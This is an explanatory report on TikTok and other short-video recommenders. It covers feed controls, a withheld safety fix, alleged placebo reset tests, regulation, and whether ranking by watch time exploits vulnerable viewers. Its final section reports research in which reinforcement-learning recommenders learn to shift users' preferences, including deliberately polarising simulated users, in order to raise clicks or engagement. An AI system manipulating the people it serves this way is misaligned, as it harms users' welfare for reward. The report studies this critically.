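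Kaplan and colleagues counted such a return as a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin that kept rejecting them. By this test, an account that received 25 such videos out of 200 would have relapsed if its twin received ten, although 12.5% is still far below the original 44.5%. The abstract describes many feeds as "dominated" by the topic again, which is a stronger claim than the counts alone can support.

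It is also unclear whether TikTok retained information about the old interest. Any feed that responds to watching will show more recipes to an account that starts watching them. To find out, researchers would need to compare the returning account with one that started watching cooking videos at the same time but had never watched them before. If the returning account's feed filled with cooking sooner, TikTok had probably retained information about the earlier interest. The baseline accounts in this experiment skipped everything, so they can't provide that comparison.

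Betting videos may have returned less often because the accounts had so few left to watch. A feed with 1.5% betting videos shows only three in every 200. TikTok's restrictions on gambling content may also have helped.

The controls may work less well for people than they did for the program. Some users complain that "Not Interested" doesn't stop unwanted videos, and Kaplan and colleagues don't think their results contradict this. A reduction can be statistically clear and still be smaller than users expect. The program also pressed the button after every matching video it detected, which few people would do. But the program never developed a new interest. Someone who rejects cooking videos but watches chess gives the recommender something else to show, which might make the cooking videos decline faster.

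### Correcting a guess that the viewer cannot see

Knowing what the feed has inferred would help a viewer correct it. TikTok's "Why this video" panel could show her, but Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) audited these explanations and found them inaccurate. If she gets a breakup video because she watched three others, but the panel lists its popularity in her region as the reason, she may not realise that her own viewing led to it.

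A guess that exists only as numbers in an embedding would be hard to describe even in a better panel. The viewer can reject each video as it appears, but she can't delete "responds strongly to people crying" from a list. The written profiles that *RECAP* tested would be easier to correct if the company showed them to viewers and the recommender applied their changes.

### A safeguard that TikTok withheld from some users

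A company can also keep its inference about a viewer but limit how much the feed acts on it, for example by spacing out videos about loneliness when it re-ranks them. In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when viewed repeatedly. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal mentioned this announcement in a letter to the company (U.S. Senate, 2026) and listed sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting among the subjects that the change covered.

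In August 2026, Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential TikTok document under court seal. According to the document, TikTok had withheld a safety fix from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure how the fix affected use of the app. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* recounts the report in detail.

Engineers call this a holdout test. A company gives a new feature to most users and keeps a smaller group on the old version, often for a long time, to measure lasting effects. A typical A/B test instead starts by trying the feature on a small group. TikTok's document calls this test a "backtest", and it ran for up to a year.

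TikTok described the decision in the document as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", or daily active users (quoted in Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*). A larger control group makes such measurements more precise, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If TikTok had 150 million American users and half of them opened the app on a given day, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about 0.03 percentage points with 10% of users in the control group and about 0.08 points with 1%. In that case, TikTok could have given the safeguard to 13.5 million more people and still detected very small changes in daily use.

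The document recommended control groups of less than 1% and tests of seven days. It noted that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million American users without an update. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common in the industry, but that this one's control group was too large. He also thought TikTok should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide.

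#### One teenager's feed

The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York. TikTok randomly selected his account on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide in February. After Businessweek asked TikTok about teenagers' safety, the company reviewed the videos he had seen and described its findings in the March 2023 document.

Chase saw 7,563 videos in the last two weeks of his life, or about 540 a day. TikTok found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but did not break its rules. Almost 10%, or roughly 50 a day, did break them. According to the document, the company's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". Bloomberg's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, describes a filter bubble as repetitive content that the algorithm predicted he would want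 to watch.

By TikTok's own count, sad themes made up at least 73% of a real teenager's feed over two weeks. This is evidence against the objection that only a program could end up with a feed like that of kentucky_96. But TikTok reviewed the teenager's account because he had died, so the figures don't show how common such feeds are.

The case also can't show what the safeguard would have changed, or what part the videos played in his death. The full test could provide better evidence about the safeguard, because TikTok assigned users at random and could compare how many sad or rule-breaking videos each group received. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked for that comparison and gave the company until 1 September 2026 to answer. They also asked whether TikTok had ever rejected or weakened a safety feature because it might reduce use of the app.

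TikTok said the 2022 test was routine and that it had since refined its testing. In a statement to Businessweek, it said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and described its efforts to remove content that breaks its rules. Less than a tenth of the videos in Chase's feed broke those rules. The other sad videos complied, so TikTok could reduce them only by recommending fewer.

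Later tests suggest that TikTok's measures against repetition are weak even for people who receive them. Amnesty's hand-operated accounts in 2025 and the accounts used to linger on mental health videos in January 2026 showed no clear signs of such limits. But both tests came years after the withheld change, so TikTok may have altered its safeguards in between.

Holdout groups also make audits harder to interpret. If a company withholds a safeguard from a random 10% of accounts, an audit with 14 accounts has a 77% chance of including at least one without it. The company's own experiments could therefore cause some of the unexplained differences between test accounts that follow the same rule.

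### The disputed test of a reset button

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and filed an updated complaint in August 2026. A judge later ordered parts of it unsealed. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reported the new claims on 7 October. They concern Algo Refresh, a tool for users who want to reset their recommendations and escape unwanted or potentially harmful content.

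The lawsuit alleges that TikTok gave thousands of people who used its feed-reset tool, including children and teenagers, a version that did nothing, and that they believed their feeds had been reset. According to the complaint, TikTok ran such tests repeatedly in 2023, comparing these users with those who received the working version to see how the reset affected time in the app and advertising revenue.

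A placebo group has a legitimate scientific use here. People who ask for a reset are probably unhappy with their feeds, so they may behave differently from other viewers whether or not the reset works. Comparing people who get the reset with people who ask for one but don't get it removes that problem. But TikTok allegedly let people in the placebo group believe they had the protection they had asked for. According to the lawsuit, a TikTok product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

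James also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users that it would reset the algorithm. A recommender could produce this effect by keeping a person's older history but ignoring it for a while. The feed would return to its earlier guesses once the system started using the old records again. Researchers could test this by giving several accounts the same viewing history, resetting half of them and following all of them for weeks.

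TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok acknowledged in a court filing that its tests may leave "a portion of platform traffic" with the original version of a feature, but denied that this made the app less safe for those users. TikTok said that it, like most companies, regularly tests new features to understand how they work in practice.

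Earlier litigation revealed TikTok's test results for another control, a prompt that appears after 60 minutes of use in a day. The prompt reduced average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or by 1.4%, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). A project manager wrote that the aim was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", not reducing the time people spent. The prompt was not designed to change what the feed recommends, but its small effect shows that a control's existence is poor evidence that it works.

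### What regulators can require

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. There, a person's past viewing no longer determines what plays next. Switching to this version changes the feed more reliably than repeatedly skipping videos. In the experiments described earlier, people used TikTok or Douyin less when personalisation was reduced or switched off.

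However, switching off personalisation removes wanted recommendations as well as unwanted ones. The woman on the bus would lose her dumpling videos along with any breakup videos she wanted to avoid. A feed without profiling may still show upsetting videos, since Amnesty's accounts received sad ones before they had signalled any preference. And if TikTok keeps the viewing history, it could use the same evidence again when the viewer switches personalisation back on.

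The law also requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, which puts less of the burden on individual viewers. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the Act in February 2024, partly over whether the app's design encourages addictive use and draws people into rabbit holes. A regulator with access to TikTok's internal tests could directly compare feeds with and without a safeguard, while outside researchers have to infer its effect from a few accounts.

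Lawsuits in the United States have had mixed results. Chase Nasca's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023, but a judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The parents' appeal was pending in August 2026. States have had more success by suing over the app's design and the company's statements about safety. In September 2026, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there.

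Meta's settlement with nearly every American state could add to the pressure. Meta agreed to change its platforms and pay up to $18 billion, but $5.3 billion of that depends on whether TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, commit to similar changes and make comparable payments to the states' programmes for children.

Congress is considering a more general obligation. The Kids Online Safety Act, which a Senate committee approved on 5 August 2026, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use. The House passed its own bill in June but left out that requirement because of concerns about constitutional free speech protections.

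A duty to prevent harm would give companies a reason to measure more than daily use, but it would not by itself show which changes to a feed work. Researchers could test the new protections in the Alabama settlement by copying the same viewing history to accounts registered to teenagers in Alabama and in a neighbouring state, then counting the sad videos each group receives. If the protections affect recommendations, the two groups' feeds should differ.

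## Does the system detect weaknesses, or only what holds attention?

Senators, states and regulators want to know whether TikTok harms people, but its recommender mostly uses how long people watch. Let e be how much a kind of video increases one person's watch time, compared with whatever else the feed would have played. Let h be how much that kind of video harms her, with negative values meaning it does her good. A susceptibility is an unusually high e, and a vulnerability is a high e with a positive h.

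The recommender uses every swipe to estimate how strongly a video holds the viewer's attention, but it usually has no measure of how much the video harms them. It therefore finds vulnerabilities only where the videos that hold a viewer's attention are also the ones that harm them.

### Equal watching, opposite effects

In announcing its work on clusters of similar videos, TikTok (2021) acknowledged that a breakup video can reinforce a bad experience for someone who has just left a relationship. A songwriter who collects breakup stories may watch the same video for just as long. The numbers below are invented, and h is the drop in mood per video on a ten-point scale.

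| | Songwriter | Recently separated woman |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on an ordinary video | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time spent on a breakup video | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| e | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| h | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Extra watching from 20 breakup videos | 400 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Mood after 20 breakup videos | 2 points higher | 2 points lower |

A recommender that ranks videos by expected watch time would treat these two people identically. If it could also measure h, it might add 300 seconds for each point of mood gained and subtract 300 for each point lost. A breakup video would then score 20 + 30 = 50 seconds for the songwriter and 20 − 30 = −10 seconds for the woman, so only her feed would stop showing breakup videos.

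The harm from ranking by e alone depends on how often e and h coincide. Suppose 5% of all kinds of video harm the woman. If 5% of the kinds that hold her attention also harm her, the feed exposes her to no more harm than a random selection would. If the figure is 20%, it exposes her to four times as much, even though nobody looked for her weak points. Ranking by watch time can also protect her. If footage of accidents upsets her and she immediately swipes it away, the feed will learn to stop showing it, so the harmful videos that remain will be those that keep her watching.

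Test accounts cannot measure this overlap, because nothing a program watches can harm it.

### The case for trusting watch time

Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people's choices show what they want. Applied to a feed, the argument is that a viewer can easily skip any video, so if she stays, she presumably prefers it to whatever might come next. On this view, she also knows her own tastes better than a company does, so more watching means that the feed is serving her better. Researchers often make a milder version of this assumption. Masood and colleagues, for instance, treat the percentage of a video watched as positively correlated with interest.

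Some evidence fits the argument. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that when Meta tested feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Someone who trusts watch time as a measure of quality would say these people used the product less because it was worse.

The alternative is also risky, because a company that overrides what people watch has to decide what is good for them and may decide badly. If TikTok assumed that breakup videos were harmful and stopped showing them, the songwriter would lose something she values.

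### A model of a divided viewer

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's model, the company wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

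The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current video. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead, and the model measures the user's welfare by system 2's judgement. After each video, system 1 wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user carries on automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 gets an average value v from each video while it is still interested, and after each one it stays interested with probability q. Watching a video also means giving up whatever else the user could have been doing, which the model values at 1 per video.

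System 2 stays interested for 1 ÷ (1 − q) videos on average and gains v − 1 from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p ÷ (1 − p) videos, each of which costs 1 and gives nothing in return. So the averages per visit are

videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p).

System 2 does not open the app if the net benefit would be negative. The results below use v = 1.5 and q = 0.9.

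| p, the pull of one more video | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A company that adjusted p to get the longest visits would choose five-sixths, where the user watches 50% more videos than at the start and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the company can change only p.

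The company can't tell from the length of a visit which situation it is in. A visit also averages 15 videos if p is 0 and the videos keep system 2 interested for longer, with q at about 0.93, but the net benefit is then 7.5. A stronger pull can be beneficial if more tempting videos are also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.4 × p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases the visit from 10 to 11 videos and the benefit from 5 to 6. At a p of 0.8, the visit increases to 14 videos but the benefit falls to 4.2, so engagement is a good guide to welfare only up to a point.

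The model shows that welfare can fall as viewing time rises, but it can't show how often this happens on TikTok. The only harm in its second phase is wasted time, so it fits the man who thinks he is having a silly evening better than the woman whose mood gets worse. It also assumes that users correctly predict their average benefit from the app and stay away when it is negative. A person who overestimates that benefit could keep using an app that leaves her worse off.

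### Comparing what people watch with what they say they want

Experiments on stated preferences ask people which posts they want and compare their answers with what an engagement-based system selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran one with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and reported it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the top ten tweets from each person's personalised feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

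The table shows how the personalised selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary.

| Rating | Difference in the personalised feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

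Twitter's own tests had found that its personalised ranking made people spend more time on the service. So engagement and stated preferences conflicted for political tweets but agreed slightly for tweets as a whole, which is some evidence against the view that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had asked for. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may ask for things that harm them or others, so their requests are no substitute for h. The re-ranking also had few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of them.

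In a later study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight news posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. However, the final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers had deliberately excluded anyone without a gap between engagement and coin allocation. They also counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news and later gave that category one coin or less. With ten coins for eight posts, one coin is nearly an average share, so it is weak evidence that someone wanted to avoid that category.

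The most relevant comparison for short video comes from Meta, which lets Instagram users see some of the interests it has inferred about them and add or remove interests. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) compared Reels that matched an interest the viewer had declared with other Reels recommended to the same group of people. Viewers liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. Through the feed's controls, they gave the matching videos 6.44 positive responses for every negative one, compared with 2.95 for the others. Yet they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds.

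A feed that ranked only by watch time would therefore tend to favour videos people had not asked for. The comparison was not randomised, so some of the difference could have other causes. For example, the matching videos may have been shorter, or the recommender may have been worse at choosing videos on newly declared subjects.

### What the model represents

Claims that a feed knows people's weaknesses often draw on research that predicts psychological traits from online behaviour. In a well-known 2013 study, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 people. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that they could predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80% of cases. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and measured scores for the five broad traits psychologists commonly use, one of which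 is a tendency towards negative emotions.

A correlation of 0.4 means the predictions account for 16% of the variation between people. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, someone using the predictions to guess whether a person is above or below average would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That can be valuable to an advertiser with millions of customers, but the advertiser learns little about any one of them. Likes from 2013 are much sparser than a modern log of watch times, so the accuracy could be quite different today.

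To make these predictions, Kosinski and colleagues needed personality questionnaires to compare with the likes, and a feed normally has none. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* similarly surveyed 1,590 people about their TikTok use before inviting them to donate their data. A recommender trained only to predict watching has no such answers to learn from.

Even if researchers could predict depression from a viewer's embedding, the recommender might not use that information. Suppose depressed people watch more videos at three in the morning, and the embedding reflects when a person watches. A researcher with questionnaire results could then train a second model to predict depression from the embedding. But the recommender might use viewing times only to favour quiet videos at night, for night-shift workers and depressed people alike. An engineer could test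 this by changing the part of the embedding that predicts depression and checking whether the recommendations change. She would also have to make sure she hadn't changed something else, such as the taste for quiet videos.

A recommender can also exploit a weakness without representing it. It can follow a breakup video with one about loneliness just because the same people linger on both. Jamie and colleagues found that accounts got similar feeds whether they had searched for help or expressed distress, which is consistent with a system that selects videos by subject, regardless of the viewer's state of mind.

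The interests that Meta displays offer a partial view of what such a system infers. In Guo and colleagues' study, 393 people rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of those they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being personally interested, and another 29% were interests that had passed. The first group makes up

0.115 × 0.41 ≈ 4.7%

of everything displayed. These entries are the nearest thing in the study to a susceptibility that the viewer does not endorse. But Meta removes weakly supported entries and applies a policy filter before it shows the list, so 4.7% may understate how often the recommender acts on such responses.

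Google has tried to separate watching from approval within the model. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that the same watch time on YouTube Shorts can come from enjoyment, passive viewing or inattention. Their model summarises each view in three numbers, for consumption, active response and whether the response was positive or negative. Videos that viewers liked and disliked scored about the same on consumption, but 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on whether the response was positive or negative. Using the model to help rank videos raised Google's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% in a two-week test.

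A recommender can distinguish approval from watching if engineers train it on signals such as likes and dislikes, but these can be too rare to predict well. Averaged across possible cut-offs, about 32% of the views that the model flagged as likely to get a like did get one, but only about 0.5% of those flagged for a dislike got a dislike. Dislikes also don't measure harm. The separated woman may never dislike a breakup video, even if it harms her, because she recognises herself in it.

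### Surveys and return visits

Companies can fairly reply that their recommenders no longer learn only from behaviour. TikTok places surveys in the For You feed, as Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe. One asks whether the viewer liked a recent video, and another asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. The possible reasons include that it is hateful, violent, disgusting or sexually suggestive. A model predicts how each viewer would answer, and the recommender adds the predictions to the video's score:

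final score = sum of (weight × predicted survey answer) + scores for likes, follows and so on.

After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers in which viewers called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. This is a small step towards measuring h. But a calm, well-made breakup video could be suitable for TikTok and still be bad for the woman who has just separated.

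Meta asks Facebook users how well a video matches their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a true interest, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

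Kuaishou found a similar pattern when it asked viewers whether they were satisfied with a video. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking model on the answers and tested it for a week in two parts of the service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, and watch time rose by 0.6% and 0.5%.

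Satisfaction and engagement rose together in both tests, which supports the revealed-preference argument for the average viewer and video. However, companies have less reason to launch and publish changes that make people happier but reduce use. Averages can also hide people for whom satisfaction and engagement diverge.

Surveys rarely reach those people often enough to correct their feeds individually. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of views, and viewers respond less than 2% of the time:

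0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

or at most one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 332 videos a day, the average in Masood and colleagues' study, would give about one answer a month. The model has to fill in the rest from people who behave similarly. If the songwriter and the separated woman have similar viewing histories, her predicted answer may largely be his or hers, whoever happened to respond. And the woman might truthfully say that a breakup video matched her interests.

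Another defence is that companies care about long-term use, which a harmful feed would damage. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey at Meta that asks people how likely they are to return to the app for more posts like the one they just saw. Their answers predicted next-day return better than likes and other engagement signals did. The answers had a correlation of 0.63 with ratings of whether a video was worth the viewer's time, so the two measures overlap but are far from identical.

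Whether someone returns the next day is a weak test of her welfare, and a day is a short time over which to judge it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person returns as long as her net benefit is not negative. A company that tracked return visits would notice if it pushed p to 0.9, because she would stop coming, but it would not notice at five-sixths, where she gains nothing and still comes back. People who use an app compulsively may return even when it makes them worse off.

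### What would count as evidence of targeting

A simple formula separates a system that targets weakness from one that merely runs into it:

score = a × e + b × h.

A system that ranks only by watching has a positive a and a b of zero. Surveys about unsuitable videos may make b slightly negative for some kinds of harm. A system that targets weakness itself would have a positive b. If two videos were expected to hold the woman's attention equally long, it would tend to choose the one that is worse for her.

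The most direct evidence that the system detects weaknesses would be inside the company. It would show that engineers trained the recommender on a label for distress, or gave it one as an input, and then rewarded it for showing distressed people more of what distresses them. Neither the simplified formula in the document leaked in 2021 nor the one Yu and colleagues describe includes such a reward. But both leave most of the system undisclosed, and a reward for something else, such as comments, could indirectly favour harmful videos.

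A regulator with access to TikTok's data could also test whether b is positive. It could find 10,000 cases in which the recommender chose between two videos with the same predicted watch time for a viewer, and clinicians who knew the viewer's circumstances judged that one of the two would harm her. If harm made no difference, the recommender would choose the harmful video about 5,000 times, give or take 100. A count of 5,300 would be too high to attribute to chance. The regulator would then have to check whether harmful videos attract more comments or shares, which may also raise a video's score.

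Showing that e and h go together would take different evidence, and it would matter even if b were zero. TikTok's randomised test of its withheld safety fix is one possible source. If the people who went without the fix used TikTok more and also reported feeling worse, the repetitive videos that the fix was meant to break up would have both positive e and positive h. A company that saw this result and kept ranking by watch time would know that its recommender was detecting vulnerabilities, even though nobody had designed it to.

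## Can a feed change what a viewer is susceptible to?

So far, this report has treated how long a breakup video holds someone as a fixed trait for the feed to discover. But a month of breakup videos might make the recently separated woman linger on them longer, or make her sick of them. If the feed's own choices change what a viewer wants, that change is a preference shift.

### When the loop settles and when it runs away

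Suppose the ordinary mix of sad videos in a feed makes a viewer linger on such videos for one second longer each week. Let m be the total number of seconds added since she started. If she saw no more sad videos, 60% of m would remain a week later. But the feed also responds to her. For each second of m, it shows ten more sad videos a week, and each of those adds another 0.03 seconds. Every second of m therefore turns into

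c = 0.6 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.9 seconds

by the following week, and

next week's m = c × this week's m + 1.

The table shows what happens with three values of c. All the numbers are invented.

| | m after 1 week | After 10 weeks | After 20 weeks | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.6, the feed ignores her response | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Settles at 2.5 |
| c = 0.9, each extra video adds 0.03 seconds | 1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | Settles at 10 |
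| c = 1.1, each extra video adds 0.05 seconds | 1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | Keeps growing |

When c is below 1, the loop settles at 1 ÷ (1 − c). When it is above 1, the loop keeps growing, though a real viewer would reach a limit because videos end and days have only so many hours. Even a loop that settles can matter, since personalisation makes the final shift four times as large in this example. If extra sad videos bored her instead, they would lower c and dampen the loop.

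*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a loop of the same form. In its simulation, clicking on an item changes a user's interest in it by a fixed amount, ignoring it has the opposite effect, and interests do not fade over time. Four of the five recommenders tested soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. The fifth chose items at random and changed interests much more slowly. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly sped up the loop more than one that used Thompson sampling, so better prediction can make the problem worse.

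They suggest continually adding new items so that the system can limit how often it shows each one. Short-video apps have plenty of new clips. But if the subject of heartbreak strengthens a viewer's response, a new clip about heartbreak will strengthen it as much as an old one.

### Side effect or strategy

A recommender that predicts only the next watch can cause this loop even though it isn't rewarded for changing the viewer. It shows the woman more sad videos because she lingers on them now, and any increase in her response is a side effect.

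Training a feed on long-run results can reward it for changing a viewer's tastes. Suppose video A would hold a viewer for 20 seconds and leave her tastes as they are. Video B would hold her for 15 seconds but change her tastes so that she watches each of the next 100 videos for 0.1 seconds longer. A system trained on the next watch picks A, while one trained on total watch time picks B, because 15 + 100 × 0.1 = 25 seconds.

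Engineers use a discount factor, which reduces the value of each later step, to control how far ahead such a system looks. With a factor of 0.9 per video, B's later benefit is worth only 0.9 seconds, so A wins. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth 6.3 seconds, and B wins by 21.3 seconds to 20. By choosing B, the system gives up five seconds of watch time now to change her later behaviour, which is the sign of a strategy.

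### Simulated users who can be changed

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) used this method to train a recommender to collect clicks on 30 political articles per user. One simulated user, on the strong left, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the other side made users more likely to click on articles from their own.

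The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of each run identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it gave them what they already liked.

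The unwelcome articles came early because the recommender needed time afterwards to make up for the lost clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. If that raised her chance of clicking left-wing articles from 40% to 42%, the recommender would need to show her 15 left-wing articles to recover the loss.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing its users' preferences. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different choices if its recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

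The result depends on the assumption that opposing articles polarise people. Some studies of social media support this, but the simulation reduces their findings to a simple rule. Its users also stay for all 30 articles, whereas real people might leave during the second quarter. A crude alternative that chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as many clicks. A good score therefore didn't require tampering, but repeated training kept producing tampering anyway.

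#### Measuring and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared training on immediate engagement with training on long-term engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers scored the items each user chose by her preferences at the time, her original preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which they used to approximate having no recommender.

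They also trained a version on all three scores, which penalised it for moving users too far.

| Training | Score by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose were worthless by their original standards. Training on immediate engagement also shifted preferences, though less. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced engagement by 30% relative to long-term training. That loss is far larger than the half-percent gains that short-video companies report, although Carroll and colleagues call it slight.

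A company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. A penalised recommender trained with that model still stayed close to users' original preferences, scoring 5.61.

In the simulation, users behaved more predictably if their preferences moved to certain places. This made them easier to engage, which long-term training could exploit. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The penalty is also cautious by design, and could make a feed less likely to introduce someone to chess if random videos would never have interested her in it.

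#### When looking only one step ahead is not enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that training on immediate results alone can fail to remove the incentive to change users. The study used a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did.

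The researchers then ran many such learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large groups often ended up cooperating. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score better over time, so this copying spread their behaviour, even though each learner's training still counted only the current round.

A simulated news recommender showed the same pattern. When the simulation used 20 learners and selected for accurate predictions, users' interests changed faster and further than they did without selection. The extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy.

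In this simulation, putting an article at the top always increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top articles visit less. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these effects into the environment and tested only whether selection would increase them. To support the assumption that interest grows, they cite evidence that seeing a false news story makes it seem more accurate, but believing a story is different from wanting more stories like it.

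### How far ahead short-video companies look

Companies also select among recommenders by testing new versions on live users and keeping those that do better. Guan and colleagues' month-long test on Douyin measured, among other things, how active people were over 30 days. *SWIM* (2026), which describes a re-ranking method for Kuaishou's main feed, reports a 0.351% rise in time spent in the app and a 0.048% rise in seven-day retention, a measure of whether people keep coming back. Such tests could favour a version that changes viewers even if its model predicts only the next watch. This selection pressure is probably much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, which copied the best performers every ten steps.

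Kuaishou has also trained a recommender directly on return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a live system that learns to shorten the time between people's visits to the app. For each request, the system sets eight weights for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, and the feed shows the six videos with the highest combined scores. After 100 days, people were opening the app 0.45% more often than under the previous method, and next-day retention was up by 0.053%.

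The system's discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so an absence 14 visits later counts about half as much as the next one. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 14 visits take less than three days, and an absence more than 18 days away counts less than 1% as much as the next one. This horizon is long compared with predicting the next watch, but short compared with the time it may take to change a person's tastes. The training also rewards immediate watching and interactions.

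The systems described in papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in how far ahead they optimize. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a method that optimizes for lasting relationships between viewers and creators. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The reinforcement learning in *OneRec Technical Report* rewards the model for the predicted score of each single video. This doesn't directly reward giving up one watch to gain later ones, so a feed that uses reinforcement learning isn't necessarily optimized for the long term.

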